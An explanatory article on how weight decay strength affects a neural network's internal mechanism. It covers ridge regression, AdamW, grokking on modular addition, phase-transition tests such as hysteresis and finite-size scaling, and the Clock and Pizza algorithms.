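# Abrupt and Smooth Changes in a Neural Network's Internal Mechanism as Regularization Strength Varies

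## Regularization strength and what a network learns inside

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Most training methods also penalize large weights, because a network with very large weights can fit noise in its examples as well as the underlying pattern. The regularization strength, β, sets how heavy this penalty is. Practitioners usually try several values of β and keep the one that gives the most accurate results on examples outside the training set.

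A network's accuracy does not determine its internal mechanism, the computation that turns input into output. Suppose a researcher runs a sweep, training the same network a hundred times with the same examples, random starting weights and number of steps, and raising only the regularization strength β from near zero to a very large value. The researcher then works out what computation each network performs. The computation may change gradually, so that network 41 does almost exactly what network 40 does and small differences add up across the sweep. Or the first 62 networks may all solve the task in much the same way and network 63 in another. Someone who inspects one network can reasonably expect its neighbours in the sweep to work similarly if the change is gradual, but that expectation can be badly wrong where the change is abrupt.

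### The penalty and the decay

The training error measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. The most common way to restrain the weights is to add an L2 penalty, which is β times the sum of the squared weights. Training then tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = training error + β × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

When β = 0, the loss depends only on how well the network fits the data. When β is very large, the network with the lowest total loss has weights close to zero, and its output barely depends on its input. Between these extremes, making a weight larger lowers the total loss only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Because the penalty squares the weights, it also depends on how the network spreads its computation across them. One weight of 2 adds 4β to the loss, while two weights of 1 add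 2β. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs but have different penalties, so β can favour one mechanism over another.

Weight decay is a second recipe, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. For plain gradient descent it comes to the same thing. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way downhill on the total, by an amount equal to the learning rate η times the slope. The slope of βw² is 2βw, so one step gives

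new w = (1 − 2ηβ) × w − η × (slope of the training error)

With η = 0.1 and β = 0.01, every weight loses 0.2 percent of its size at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that this shrinkage matches an L2 penalty and point out that the fraction lost per step includes the learning rate as a factor. Changing η while holding that fraction fixed therefore changes the L2 penalty too.

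### Ridge regression, where nothing switches

The effect of β is easiest to see in a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w times x. Let x and y both average zero. Fitting such a model with an L2 penalty is ridge regression, a standard method in statistics. The total is the average of (y − wx)² plus βw², and multiplying it out gives

total = variance of y − 2w × covariance + w² × (variance of x + β)

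Here the covariance is the average of x times y. For any β this is a parabola in w, a single bowl with a single lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

w = covariance / (variance of x + β)

The table gives the results for y = x and a variance of 1, which make the weight without a penalty equal to 1.

| β | Best weight w | Training error | Training error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
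| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

No threshold occurs anywhere in the table or between its rows. The weight has fallen to half at β = 1, where β equals the variance, but nothing else happens there: the curve has no jump and no corner, and its slope, −1/(1 + β)², changes as gently at that point as around it. Nor does the weight ever reach zero, so there is no value of β at which the model stops using its input. (A careless sweep could still suggest a switch. A researcher who tried only β = 0.01 and β = 100 would find weights of 0.99 and 0.01.)

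The same holds with many inputs. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove that ridge regression has no transition at any positive β. The penalty multiplies the weight along each independent direction in the data by variance/(variance + β). At β = 1, a direction with variance 10 keeps 91 percent of its weight and a direction with variance 0.1 keeps 9 percent. As β increases, weights along low-variance directions shrink sooner than those along high-variance ones, but all of them shrink gradually.

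A penalty on the weights therefore does not create a threshold by itself. Depth is one possible source, since Ziyin and Ueda find that with a single hidden layer, the best weights are exactly zero above a finite β. Ridge regression is also a limited baseline because it has only one way of computing an answer. Its weights can grow or shrink, but it has no second mechanism to switch to.

### Why AdamW is different

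Most people use an optimizer other than plain gradient descent. An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into steps, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many current frameworks. AdamW is a variant of Adam, an older optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent slopes have been. If the L2 penalty is added to the slope, Adam divides the penalty's pull too, so the penalty has little effect on weights with large slopes. Loshchilov and Hutter designed AdamW to avoid this. It does the division first and shrinks the weights separately, so every weight loses the same fraction of its value.

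Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when the divisors differ from weight to weight, no ordinary L2 penalty of any strength reproduces AdamW's separate shrinking of the weights. If the divisors stayed fixed during training, AdamW would match an L2 penalty that scaled each weight's term in proportion to its divisor. Real divisors change at every step, so this equivalence is only a guide to intuition.

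AdamW instead seems to act more like a cap on the size of the weights than a penalty on it. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove that if a run using the whole training set at every step converges, it reaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum of the unpenalized training error, subject to no weight exceeding 1/β in size. If the error is convex, that point is the true minimum under the cap. The result assumes convergence, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Cautious Weight Decay* that nobody has established in general.

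In the one-weight example, the weight under the L2 penalty starts decreasing from 1 as soon as β rises above zero. Under the cap, the limit is w = 1 for every β up to 1, because the cap does not yet bind, and then w = 1/β, which is 0.5 at β = 2 and 0.1 at β = 10. The curve therefore has a corner at β = 1. (Practical versions of AdamW add a tiny constant to the divisor, which the theorem leaves out and which would round the corner very slightly.) The same data and model thus give a threshold under the cap but not under the L2 penalty. Theorems about "error plus β times squared weights" apply to AdamW runs only approximately, and the approximation can be wrong about whether the change is smooth.

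### Circuits and a task to find them in

A model with one weight has no internal structure to study. In larger networks, researchers look for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. The standard task for testing how a network's internal mechanism changes with regularization strength is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed third number. Clocks do this with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 as the divisor, 100 + 50 gives 150, which leaves a remainder of 37.

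The task suits the purpose because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to check them all, and because a network can answer them in two very different ways. It can store the training pairs like a lookup table, or it can carry out a calculation that works for every pair. Both methods give the right answer on the training pairs, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

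Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the full calculation. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on 30 percent of the pairs, using AdamW with β = 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size. After training, it represented each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two angles wraps around the circle just as the remainder wraps around at 113. For every candidate answer c, the network then computed the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct. It did this at five frequencies, each a different number of turns around the circle as the input runs from 0 to 113. The five waves add up at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

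To check that the network relied on this circuit, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the error significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. For modular addition, then, researchers can measure which mechanism a network uses, and they can sweep β to find the values at which it holds the table, the circle or some mixture.

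The same task made grokking famous. A network groks when it generalizes, meaning it gives right answers on examples outside its training set, long after it has memorized the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, on division with remainders modulo 97, the network answered nearly all training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen questions only around step 1,000,000. That run used no weight decay, but weight decay helped more than any other intervention they tried and more than halved the data needed compared with most of them. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other regularization. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022),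 in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Researchers disagree about what explains grokking, but β plays a part in most accounts.

### Sudden along which axis?

Grokking looks sudden along the axis of training time, when a researcher follows one network step by step and sees its accuracy leap. A second axis is the amount of data or the size of the model, where researchers compare finished networks trained with successively more examples or more weights. The third axis is a hyperparameter, a setting such as β that someone fixes before training. A jump along one of these axes is not evidence for a jump along another.

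Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) give one counterexample in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied a tiny network that has to represent six features in two dimensions, and whose solutions are shaped like regular polygons. They calculated which solutions are most probable given the data, and found that the hexagon replaced the pentagon as the most probable once the number of examples passed roughly 600 to 700. But in ordinary training they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon. They conclude that there is "no necessary relation" between changes in the most probable solution and changes during training, and set aside jumps driven by hyperparameters as a separate class.

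Ridge regression is another example, and its solution is already proved to vary smoothly with β. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression groks. When a model has more weights than examples, the data constrain only some combinations of the weights. Gradient descent fits those quickly. Only weight decay acts on the remaining combinations, and their random initial values add error to predictions on new examples until the decay has shrunk them. The delay therefore grows in proportion to 1/β. At Xu and colleagues' default settings, the leftover part of the initial weights shrinks by one ten-thousandth per step and takes about 7,000 steps to halve; at half the β it would take twice as long. Although generalization comes very late in training, the final solution changes with β as smoothly as in the table above. The late improvement is also gradual in the paper's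 simplest case, where the error on new examples falls by a roughly constant fraction per step. It looks like a sudden drop in the familiar plots largely because the time axis is logarithmic.

An effect of training time can also be mistaken for an effect of β. Suppose each of the hundred networks needs a number of steps proportional to 1/β before it generalizes, and all of them train for the same number of steps. The networks with small β still rely on memorized answers when training ends, while the others have generalized, so the sweep shows a sharp boundary in β. The boundary's location depends on how long the researcher trains the networks, and doubling the number of steps would move it to half the β.

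Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive a boundary of this kind for networks trained with a true L2 penalty. They then trained networks on modular addition over a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and β, and found, as predicted, that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the product of the two. Their theory also shows how accuracy can make a smooth internal change look abrupt. The useful structure inside the network grows smoothly, but an answer becomes correct only when the correct option's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong options. If many answers reach that point together, accuracy rises sharply.

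Some boundaries in their theory remain even with longer training. Above a critical β, the useful structure can no longer grow strong enough to support generalization, and at still higher β the network fails to fit even its training data. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar overall pattern in a sweep of β. Almost no network grokked below a threshold, nearly all did by about β = 0.1, and at β = 10 the networks collapsed into identical attention patterns. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in its input. Between β = 0.1 and β = 2, the time to grok fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. Because the delay depends so steeply on β, the lower boundary is the one most likely to reflect limited training time. Training the networks just below it for longer would test this directly.

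## What makes a change abrupt, and how to test for it

Even if a sweep of β shows almost no networks generalizing on one side of a boundary and nearly all of them on the other, the networks may be changing steeply but smoothly rather than switching at a threshold. Physicists have the same problem with matter. Water at normal pressure boils at one temperature, where its density drops more than a thousandfold, whereas window glass softens over hundreds of degrees and has no melting point. Their terms and tests for such cases also apply to neural networks, though some apply better than others.

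### Orders of transition

A control parameter is a quantity that the experimenter varies, such as the temperature of water or the regularization strength β. An order parameter is a number measured to identify which kind of solution the system is in, such as the density of water. For neural networks, Ziyin and Ueda use the size of the last layer's weights, which is zero only when the network ignores its input, though they note that other choices would work too. A phase is a range of β over which the kind of solution stays the same.

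Ziyin and Ueda classify transitions using a scheme borrowed from the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. The scheme is based on the best achievable loss L(β), the lowest value of training error plus penalty that any setting of the weights can reach at a given β. The order of a transition is the number of times one has to differentiate L before a jump appears. In a zeroth-order transition, L itself jumps. In a first-order transition, L is continuous but its slope jumps, so the curve has a kink. In a second-order transition, the slope is also continuous, but its rate of change jumps.

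For an L2 penalty, the slope of the loss L is itself an order parameter, so we can classify changes in a network by its loss even though the interesting change is in the weights.

### Why the best loss never jumps

For a fixed setting of the weights, the training error E and the sum of squared weights N don't depend on β. The total, E + βN, is therefore a straight line in β that equals E at β = 0 and has slope N. Every setting of the weights has its own line, and L(β) is the height of the lowest line at each β, so the graph of L is the lower edge of all these lines together.

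An edge of this kind can only bend downward. For any two values of β, the line that is lowest at the point halfway between them lies on or above L at both values, and its height at the halfway point is the average of its heights at the two values. So L at the halfway point is at least the average of L at the two values. This makes L concave, and a concave function has no jumps inside its range. We can also show directly that L has no jumps. If β rises by a tiny amount ε, the line for the current best weights rises by only εN, so L cannot rise by more than that, and L cannot fall because no line slopes downward.

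Zeroth-order transitions are therefore impossible at positive β. Ziyin and Ueda prove the same continuity for networks of any finite depth, including nonlinear ones, and find a zeroth-order transition only in the limit of infinite depth.

Where L has a slope, its slope equals that of the lowest line there, which is N for the best weights. We can check this with the one-weight ridge regression from the previous section. Its best total is β/(1 + β), whose slope is 1/(1 + β)², the square of the best weight, 1/(1 + β). In that model, infinitely many lines touch the edge one after another, so the edge is smooth.

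Because L is concave, its slope never rises as β increases. In any sweep of true minima, the sum of squares N therefore never rises and the training error never falls. If N drops suddenly at some β, so does the slope of L, which means L has a kink and the transition is first-order. If N is continuous but has a corner, as when it declines steadily to zero and stays there, the transition is second-order. Because N cannot go below zero, the number of large drops is also limited. If N is 100 at β = 0.001, for example, it can drop by 10 or more at most ten times at higher values of β.

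These results hold for any type of network, data or error measure, as long as the total is a straight line in β for fixed weights. AdamW does not minimize such a total. In the earlier example of a weight capped at 1/β, the best error is zero up to β = 1 and (1 − 1/β)² after that. This curve bends upward just past β = 1, so it can't be the minimum of a set of straight lines, which is always concave. Someone who trains with AdamW can still look for jumps in the weights, but the jumps won't necessarily appear as kinks in a concave loss curve.

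### Two rival solutions

Now suppose that a network has only two good ways of doing its task. The numbers here are made up. Solution 1 is accurate but needs large weights, with error E₁ = 0.10 and sum of squares N₁ = 50. Solution 2 is cruder and lighter, with E₂ = 0.40 and N₂ = 20. Their totals are equal when E₁ + βN₁ = E₂ + βN₂, which gives

β* = (E₂ − E₁) / (N₁ − N₂) = 0.30 / 30 = 0.01

| β | Total for solution 1 | Total for solution 2 | L(β) | Error of the best solution |
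|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.009 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| 0.011 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.020 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The best achievable loss is continuous at β*, where it equals 0.60, and only its slope changes, from 50 to 20. But a different solution achieves it on each side of β*. The error jumps up by 0.30 and the penalty drops by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20, so the changes cancel in the total. A researcher who plots only the total loss could therefore easily miss a complete change of solution, while a plot of the error or the weight norm would show it.

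In a real network, each solution also adjusts its weights as β changes, so each straight line becomes a concave curve. The same analysis of the crossing applies, with E and N measured at β*. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) finds that every first-order transition in linear networks with two or more hidden layers is such a crossing, between the losses of two local minima.

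The formula also has something to offer on modular addition. A lookup table and a circular calculation can both answer every training question, so E₁ and E₂ may be almost equal, and β* would then lie very close to zero. Above it, whichever solution has the smaller weights is the better one at every β until some third solution takes over. If an experiment finds the boundary between memorizing and generalizing at a much larger β, a crossing of this kind is probably not the reason, and limited training time is a more likely one. (And where one solution has both the lower error and the smaller weights, it wins at every β and there is no crossing at all.)

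### Sweeping up, then down

Everything so far concerns the true minimum, but training only moves the weights downhill from their current values, so it can settle in a metastable solution. Such a solution is locally stable, meaning that every small change to the weights raises the total, but a better solution exists elsewhere.

The starting weights can determine which solution training reaches. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers from starting weights of typical size 0.3 and 0.01. Over a wide range of β, one group got stuck in a local minimum. The larger starting weights favoured the solution that uses the input, and the smaller ones favoured the solution in which all weights are zero. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*, therefore distinguish the ideal path, made up of the true minimum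 at each β, from the path an actual run follows, which also depends on the optimizer, the starting weights, the speed of the sweep and the time allowed to settle.

The upward and downward paths differ in a sweep where each network starts from the final weights of the one before. In the made-up example, suppose solution 1 stays locally stable up to β = 0.016 and solution 2 stays locally stable down to β = 0.004. As β rises, the network keeps solution 1 past the crossing at 0.010 because that solution is still locally stable. At 0.016 solution 1 becomes unstable and the network switches to solution 2, which cuts its total from 0.90 to 0.72. As β falls again, the network keeps solution 2 until β reaches 0.004, where it switches back and the total drops from 0.48 to 0.30. This dependence of the switching point on the direction of the sweep is called hysteresis. Between 0.004 and 0.016, the network's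 solution depends on its history. The true crossing lies in that interval, and one can find it by measuring both solutions' totals at each β and seeing which is lower.

Hysteresis also makes the total loss jump, which L(β) cannot do. If the total loss falls as β rises, training must have been in a metastable solution. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) raised β step by step on networks that classify handwritten digits and found that both the total loss and the error jumped. They note that the switch typically happens at a larger β than the one at which the two solutions have equal loss, and that the size of this delay depends on the learning rate, the training algorithm and the starting weights.

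Direct comparisons of different histories are less common. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) found that a network with two hidden layers kept its accurate solution up to a higher β when they continued training from a lower-β solution than when they trained it from scratch. They did not then lower β again, so they traced only half of a hysteresis loop.

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the same pair studied what happens when β is lowered. They used a linear network with 170 weights, two hidden layers and two features to learn. They trained it at a β too high for it to keep the weaker feature, then lowered β and continued training. Networks with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Networks first trained at the higher β stayed with one feature for about 5,500 passes,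 then suddenly learned the second. Networks that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000 passes.

The idea is sound, but the paper gives two values of β for these runs, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption. Its formulas imply that, for the weaker feature, the losses are equal at a β of about 0.295 and the learned solution stops being stable at about 0.351. At β = 0.32, the networks would therefore have been escaping into the worse solution. Only β = 0.03 fits the account of networks trapped above a better minimum.

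These networks can escape a solution only because training is noisy. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the weights jitter and occasionally cross the barrier between two solutions. Ersoy and Wiesner predicted that the logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, a straight line fitted the averages closely (R² = 0.991). But the barrier height they inferred from the line's slope was 0.15, about fifty times the height of the lowest path over the barrier. They attribute the difference to the shape of the landscape in the other 169 directions.

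A hysteresis loop can also arise without a barrier. Training slows down near a second-order transition, as Ladewig and colleagues derive for linear networks with one hidden layer, so a sweep with too few training steps at each β lags behind the minimum in both directions. Repeating the sweep with, say, ten times as many steps at each β helps distinguish the two causes. A loop caused by lag should shrink a great deal, while one caused by a barrier should narrow only slightly, because the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height.

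The downward half of the sweep needs some noise. In linear networks with two or more hidden layers, the point where all weights are zero is a local minimum at every positive β, so plain gradient descent that reached it would stay there as β falls. It also helps to add fresh starts at each β, with both small and large initial weights. Ziyin and Ueda did something similar with nonlinear networks with two hidden layers. They trained from three sizes of initial weights and took the lowest resulting loss as their estimate of the true minimum.

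### Why one steep curve proves nothing

A hysteresis loop is good evidence for rival solutions, but many published sweeps use fresh starts only and report how many networks ended up on each side of a boundary. Such a curve can be as steep as one likes and still be smooth. A crossover is a change of this sort: it is steep, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. No sweep can separate the two by eye, because it samples a finite number of values of β and a smooth curve can always rise in the gap between two of them. (A pass-or-fail measure of success can make the rise look steeper still.)

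Averaging over random starts can cause the reverse mistake, making a genuine switch look gradual. Suppose that noise makes training end in one of the two made-up solutions at random, and that the odds in favour of the better one are e^(n × gap), where n is the size of the system and the gap is the difference between the solutions' totals. This is the standard form of such odds in statistical physics. With n = 10, the share of networks in solution 2 rises from 10 to 90 percent between β = 0.0027 and β = 0.0173, which looks gradual. With n = 1,000, the same rise takes place between β = 0.00993 and β = 0.01007.

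So the thing to measure is how the curve changes with size. At a genuine transition it keeps getting steeper as the system grows, and the steep part closes in on one value of the control parameter. At a crossover it stops getting steeper beyond some size. Physicists call the systematic version of this comparison finite-size scaling. (Ziyin and Ueda's transitions do not need it, because they concern the exact minimum of the loss, with no noise to average over, and are perfectly sharp in networks of any size.)

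### Finite-size scaling on modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They criticized earlier work for describing phase transitions based on steep curves at a single size. They set out a series of tests in advance, and the phase-transition hypothesis could fail any of them.

Bi and colleagues varied the size of the task and kept the network's size fixed, because making a network wider or deeper changes the kind of model. Their size variable is p, the divisor in modular addition, which sets how many different numbers the network has to tell apart. The control parameter is the fraction of all p² questions that the network sees in training. Weight decay stayed at 1.0 throughout. Every network was a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional internal representations, trained with AdamW for up to 40,000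 steps.

The second problem was choosing an order parameter that measured the internal change, which accuracy does not. They gave each trained network questions it had not seen in training, recorded its internal representations just before the output, and calculated how much these varied along each independent direction. The order parameter is the natural logarithm of the variation along the five strongest directions divided by the variation along all the others. It is 0 if the top five carry half of the variation and 4.6 if they carry 99 percent. Memorized answers tend to spread the variation over many directions, so they tend to give a lower value than a regular calculation, which concentrates it in a few.

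This number measures how concentrated a representation is, but not what the network computes with it. A circle takes up two directions, so a network with five circles, like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, would take up ten. Bi and colleagues found that counting the top three directions led to the same conclusion as counting the top five, but counting the top ten weakened the contrast.

The first sweep covered 13 primes p from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 networks for addition. The second sampled the region near the boundary more finely, using 6 primes from 149 to 397, 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 and again 50 starts, for another 3,300 networks. In the raw curves, the rise from spread-out to concentrated representations got visibly steeper as p grew. A crossover could also steepen to a limited extent, so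 the evidence for an abrupt change has to come from the other tests.

The next test uses a quantity that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced to locate transitions. For each prime and fraction, take the 50 values m of the order parameter and compute

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²)

If all 50 networks have the same m, then U is 2/3. If half of them have one large value and the rest are near zero, U is 1/3, and if only one in ten has the large value, it is about −2.3. So U measures how unevenly the networks behave, regardless of the units of m. Near a genuine transition, the behaviour should depend on size and training fraction only through the distance from the boundary multiplied by some power of p. At the boundary that distance is zero for every p, so U should have the same value at every size, and the curves for different primes should cross at one point.

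The crossings in the first sweep clustered around a training fraction of 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 and no significant drift with size. In the second they clustered around 0.418, and the spread narrowed to 0.019, as expected for a transition. The location is less certain than two or three digits imply, because the first sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50 and relied on interpolation. Bi and colleagues also excluded crossings outside the main cluster.

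The third test measures how much networks with the same settings differ from each other. They differ most near a boundary, where small random differences in the starting weights determine which side each network ends up on. Bi and colleagues call the variance across the 50 starts, multiplied by the number of starts, the susceptibility. Its peak should keep growing with p at a transition and level off at a crossover. They fitted the peak heights with a power of p for continued growth and a curve of the form 1 − e^(−bp) for levelling off, then compared the fits by AIC, a score that penalizes misfit and each adjustable parameter. The power law's AIC was better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than ten as strong evidence. If each prime contributes one peak, the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared misfit of the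 power law in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second. The comparisons use 13 data points in the first sweep and 6 in the second.

The last test was meant to determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous, but the results were inconclusive. At a first-order transition both solutions are present at the boundary, so some networks should have a high value of m and others a low one, with few in between. The minimum of U should then become clearly negative for large systems. In the first sweep, the minimum extrapolated to infinite p was 0.0006 ± 0.16, which if anything suggests a continuous transition. In the second, the minima for the two largest primes were negative, and the extrapolated value was −0.67 ± 0.11. But when Bi and colleagues looked at the 50 individual values near the boundary, they only ever found one hump. Because a few extreme runs can also make U negative,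 they leave the order open.

### How far the result can be trusted

Bi and colleagues have ruled out only one particular crossover. The curve 1 − e^(−bp) rises fastest at the start, and even there it grows only in proportion to p. If the real peaks grew like p² over the tested range and flattened out at p = 1,000, this curve would still fit much worse than a power law, even though the change would be a crossover. Bi and colleagues describe the curve as a minimal rival and don't claim to have tried every alternative. The largest prime they tested is only 7.5 times the smallest, so the growth could still stop at larger primes.

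Using p as the size is defensible, but raising p is not much like adding water to a pot, because it brings more possible answers and many more training questions while the network still has 128 dimensions. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the network's capacity would start to matter far beyond their range. Training time is a more immediate worry, because every prime had the same limit of 40,000 steps. At a training fraction of 0.4, a network with p = 53 has about 1,100 training questions and can go through them about 18,000 times, while one with p = 397 has about 63,000 and can go through them only 325 times. If grokking takes longest near the boundary, more of the large-p networks there may have been unfinished when training stopped, and a mixture of finished and unfinished runs would by itself raise the susceptibility peak. Training the networks with the largest primes several times longer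 would show whether the peaks remain.

A smaller gap is that all 50 networks at a given prime and fraction trained on the same questions, so the variance reflects differences in starting weights and training but not in the choice of questions.

The strongest further evidence for a transition would be a data collapse. If behaviour depends on a single combination of size and distance, rescaling the axes by suitable powers of p should make the curves for all primes coincide. Bi and colleagues tried this, but their estimates of one of the powers ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared, and one fit was so good that they suspected overfitting. They found the same pattern of crossings and growing peaks for subtraction and multiplication, with AIC gaps of 9.2 and 8.7, so the result is not specific to addition. Overall, they have good evidence that the boundary sharpens with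 p over the range they tested, but weaker evidence that it would keep sharpening indefinitely.

### The same test over β

Besides their two sweeps over training fraction, Bi and colleagues varied weight decay and training fraction together. They found that networks grok within a band of settings whose edges shift as weight decay changes. But they tested only p = 113, so their results cannot show whether the edges sharpen as p increases.

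Other finite-size studies of grokking use the remaining axis, training time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) covers eight model sizes, and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to two kinds of network. Both simulate avalanches, in which a large gradient on one weight triggers updates to others, and examine how avalanche size grows with model size at successive points in training. The first reports that this growth changes within about ten epochs of grokking.

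*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* comes closest to a test over β. Lucky Verma trained 210 small transformers on modular addition at 13 values of β and estimated that half of such models would grok at β = 0.0158, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above this threshold, the time to grok fell roughly as the distance from it raised to the power −0.757. Verma calculated the interval for this exponent as if the threshold were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

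To test the effect of size, Verma trained networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, ten of each. At β = 1 the smallest networks grokked reliably, whereas the largest collapsed into identical attention patterns. So size matters, but three values of β a factor of ten apart cannot show whether a threshold near 0.016 gets sharper as networks grow, and Verma calls the design underpowered for a data collapse. A follow-up with 280 networks used seven closely spaced values of β, two sizes and four arithmetic operations. It estimated the threshold at 0.0077 for the small networks and 0.0128 for the medium ones, but the intervals overlap, so even the direction in which the threshold moves with size is uncertain. The networks also differ in both depth and width, a mixing of model types that Bi and colleagues tried to avoid.

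Nobody appears to have run the full test over β, though it would not take much compute. It could repeat the second sweep of Bi and colleagues with 11 closely spaced values of β in place of the 11 training fractions, holding the fraction at, say, 0.5, well inside the region where networks generalize. In their first sweep, they report that 50 networks at one setting took two to four hours on A100 GPUs. At that rate, 66 settings would take roughly 130 to 260 hours, and more for the largest primes. Training would have to run longer at small β and large p, where networks take longer to grok. Otherwise the results would again depend on when the researcher stopped training. Half of the networks at each β could start from the final weights of a network trained at a neighbouring β, some from the next higher value and some from the next lower, to test for hysteresis in the same experiment.

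## When two networks count as using different mechanisms

The order parameter that Bi and colleagues used cannot distinguish two networks that calculate the answer differently but have equally concentrated representations. Showing that a mechanism changed abruptly therefore requires a test for whether two mechanisms differ, and the result can depend on the test, as it has for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a sharp boundary between two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that Zhong, Liu and colleagues had trained and found the same algorithm in both.

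### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms start with the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. The network learns to represent each number a as a list of values, called an embedding. Part of the embedding holds the number's coordinates on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the divisor, and k is the frequency.

The Clock is the full calculation they described. It adds the two angles, using the identities

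cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then compares this point with the one for each candidate answer c, and the resulting score is called a logit:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

The identities multiply values from a by values from b. Attention can do this because it scales the information it moves by weights that depend on the input.

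The Pizza needs no such multiplication. It averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs, and the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to compute. A standard neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so two neurons with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. Comparing the result with c gives

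Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

An ordinary clock face shows the difference, with p = 12, k = 1 and 30 degrees per hour. All four sums in the table have the answer 4, and 5 is one of the two closest wrong answers.

| Sum | Hours between a and b | Clock logit for 4 | Clock logit for 5 | Pizza logit for 4 | Pizza logit for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
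| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 10 + 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Clock works equally well for all four sums. The Pizza favours the right answer less strongly as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and for 11 + 5 it doesn't favour it at all, because the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre of the circle. With an odd divisor, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the preference is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several frequencies at once, since two numbers nearly opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another.

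Real networks double the angle more accurately than |cos t| − |sin t| does. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons together approximate an integral. Each neuron has a phase φ, an angle that shifts its wave, and the exact identity is

integral over φ of ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) = (2/3) × cos(w(a + b − c))

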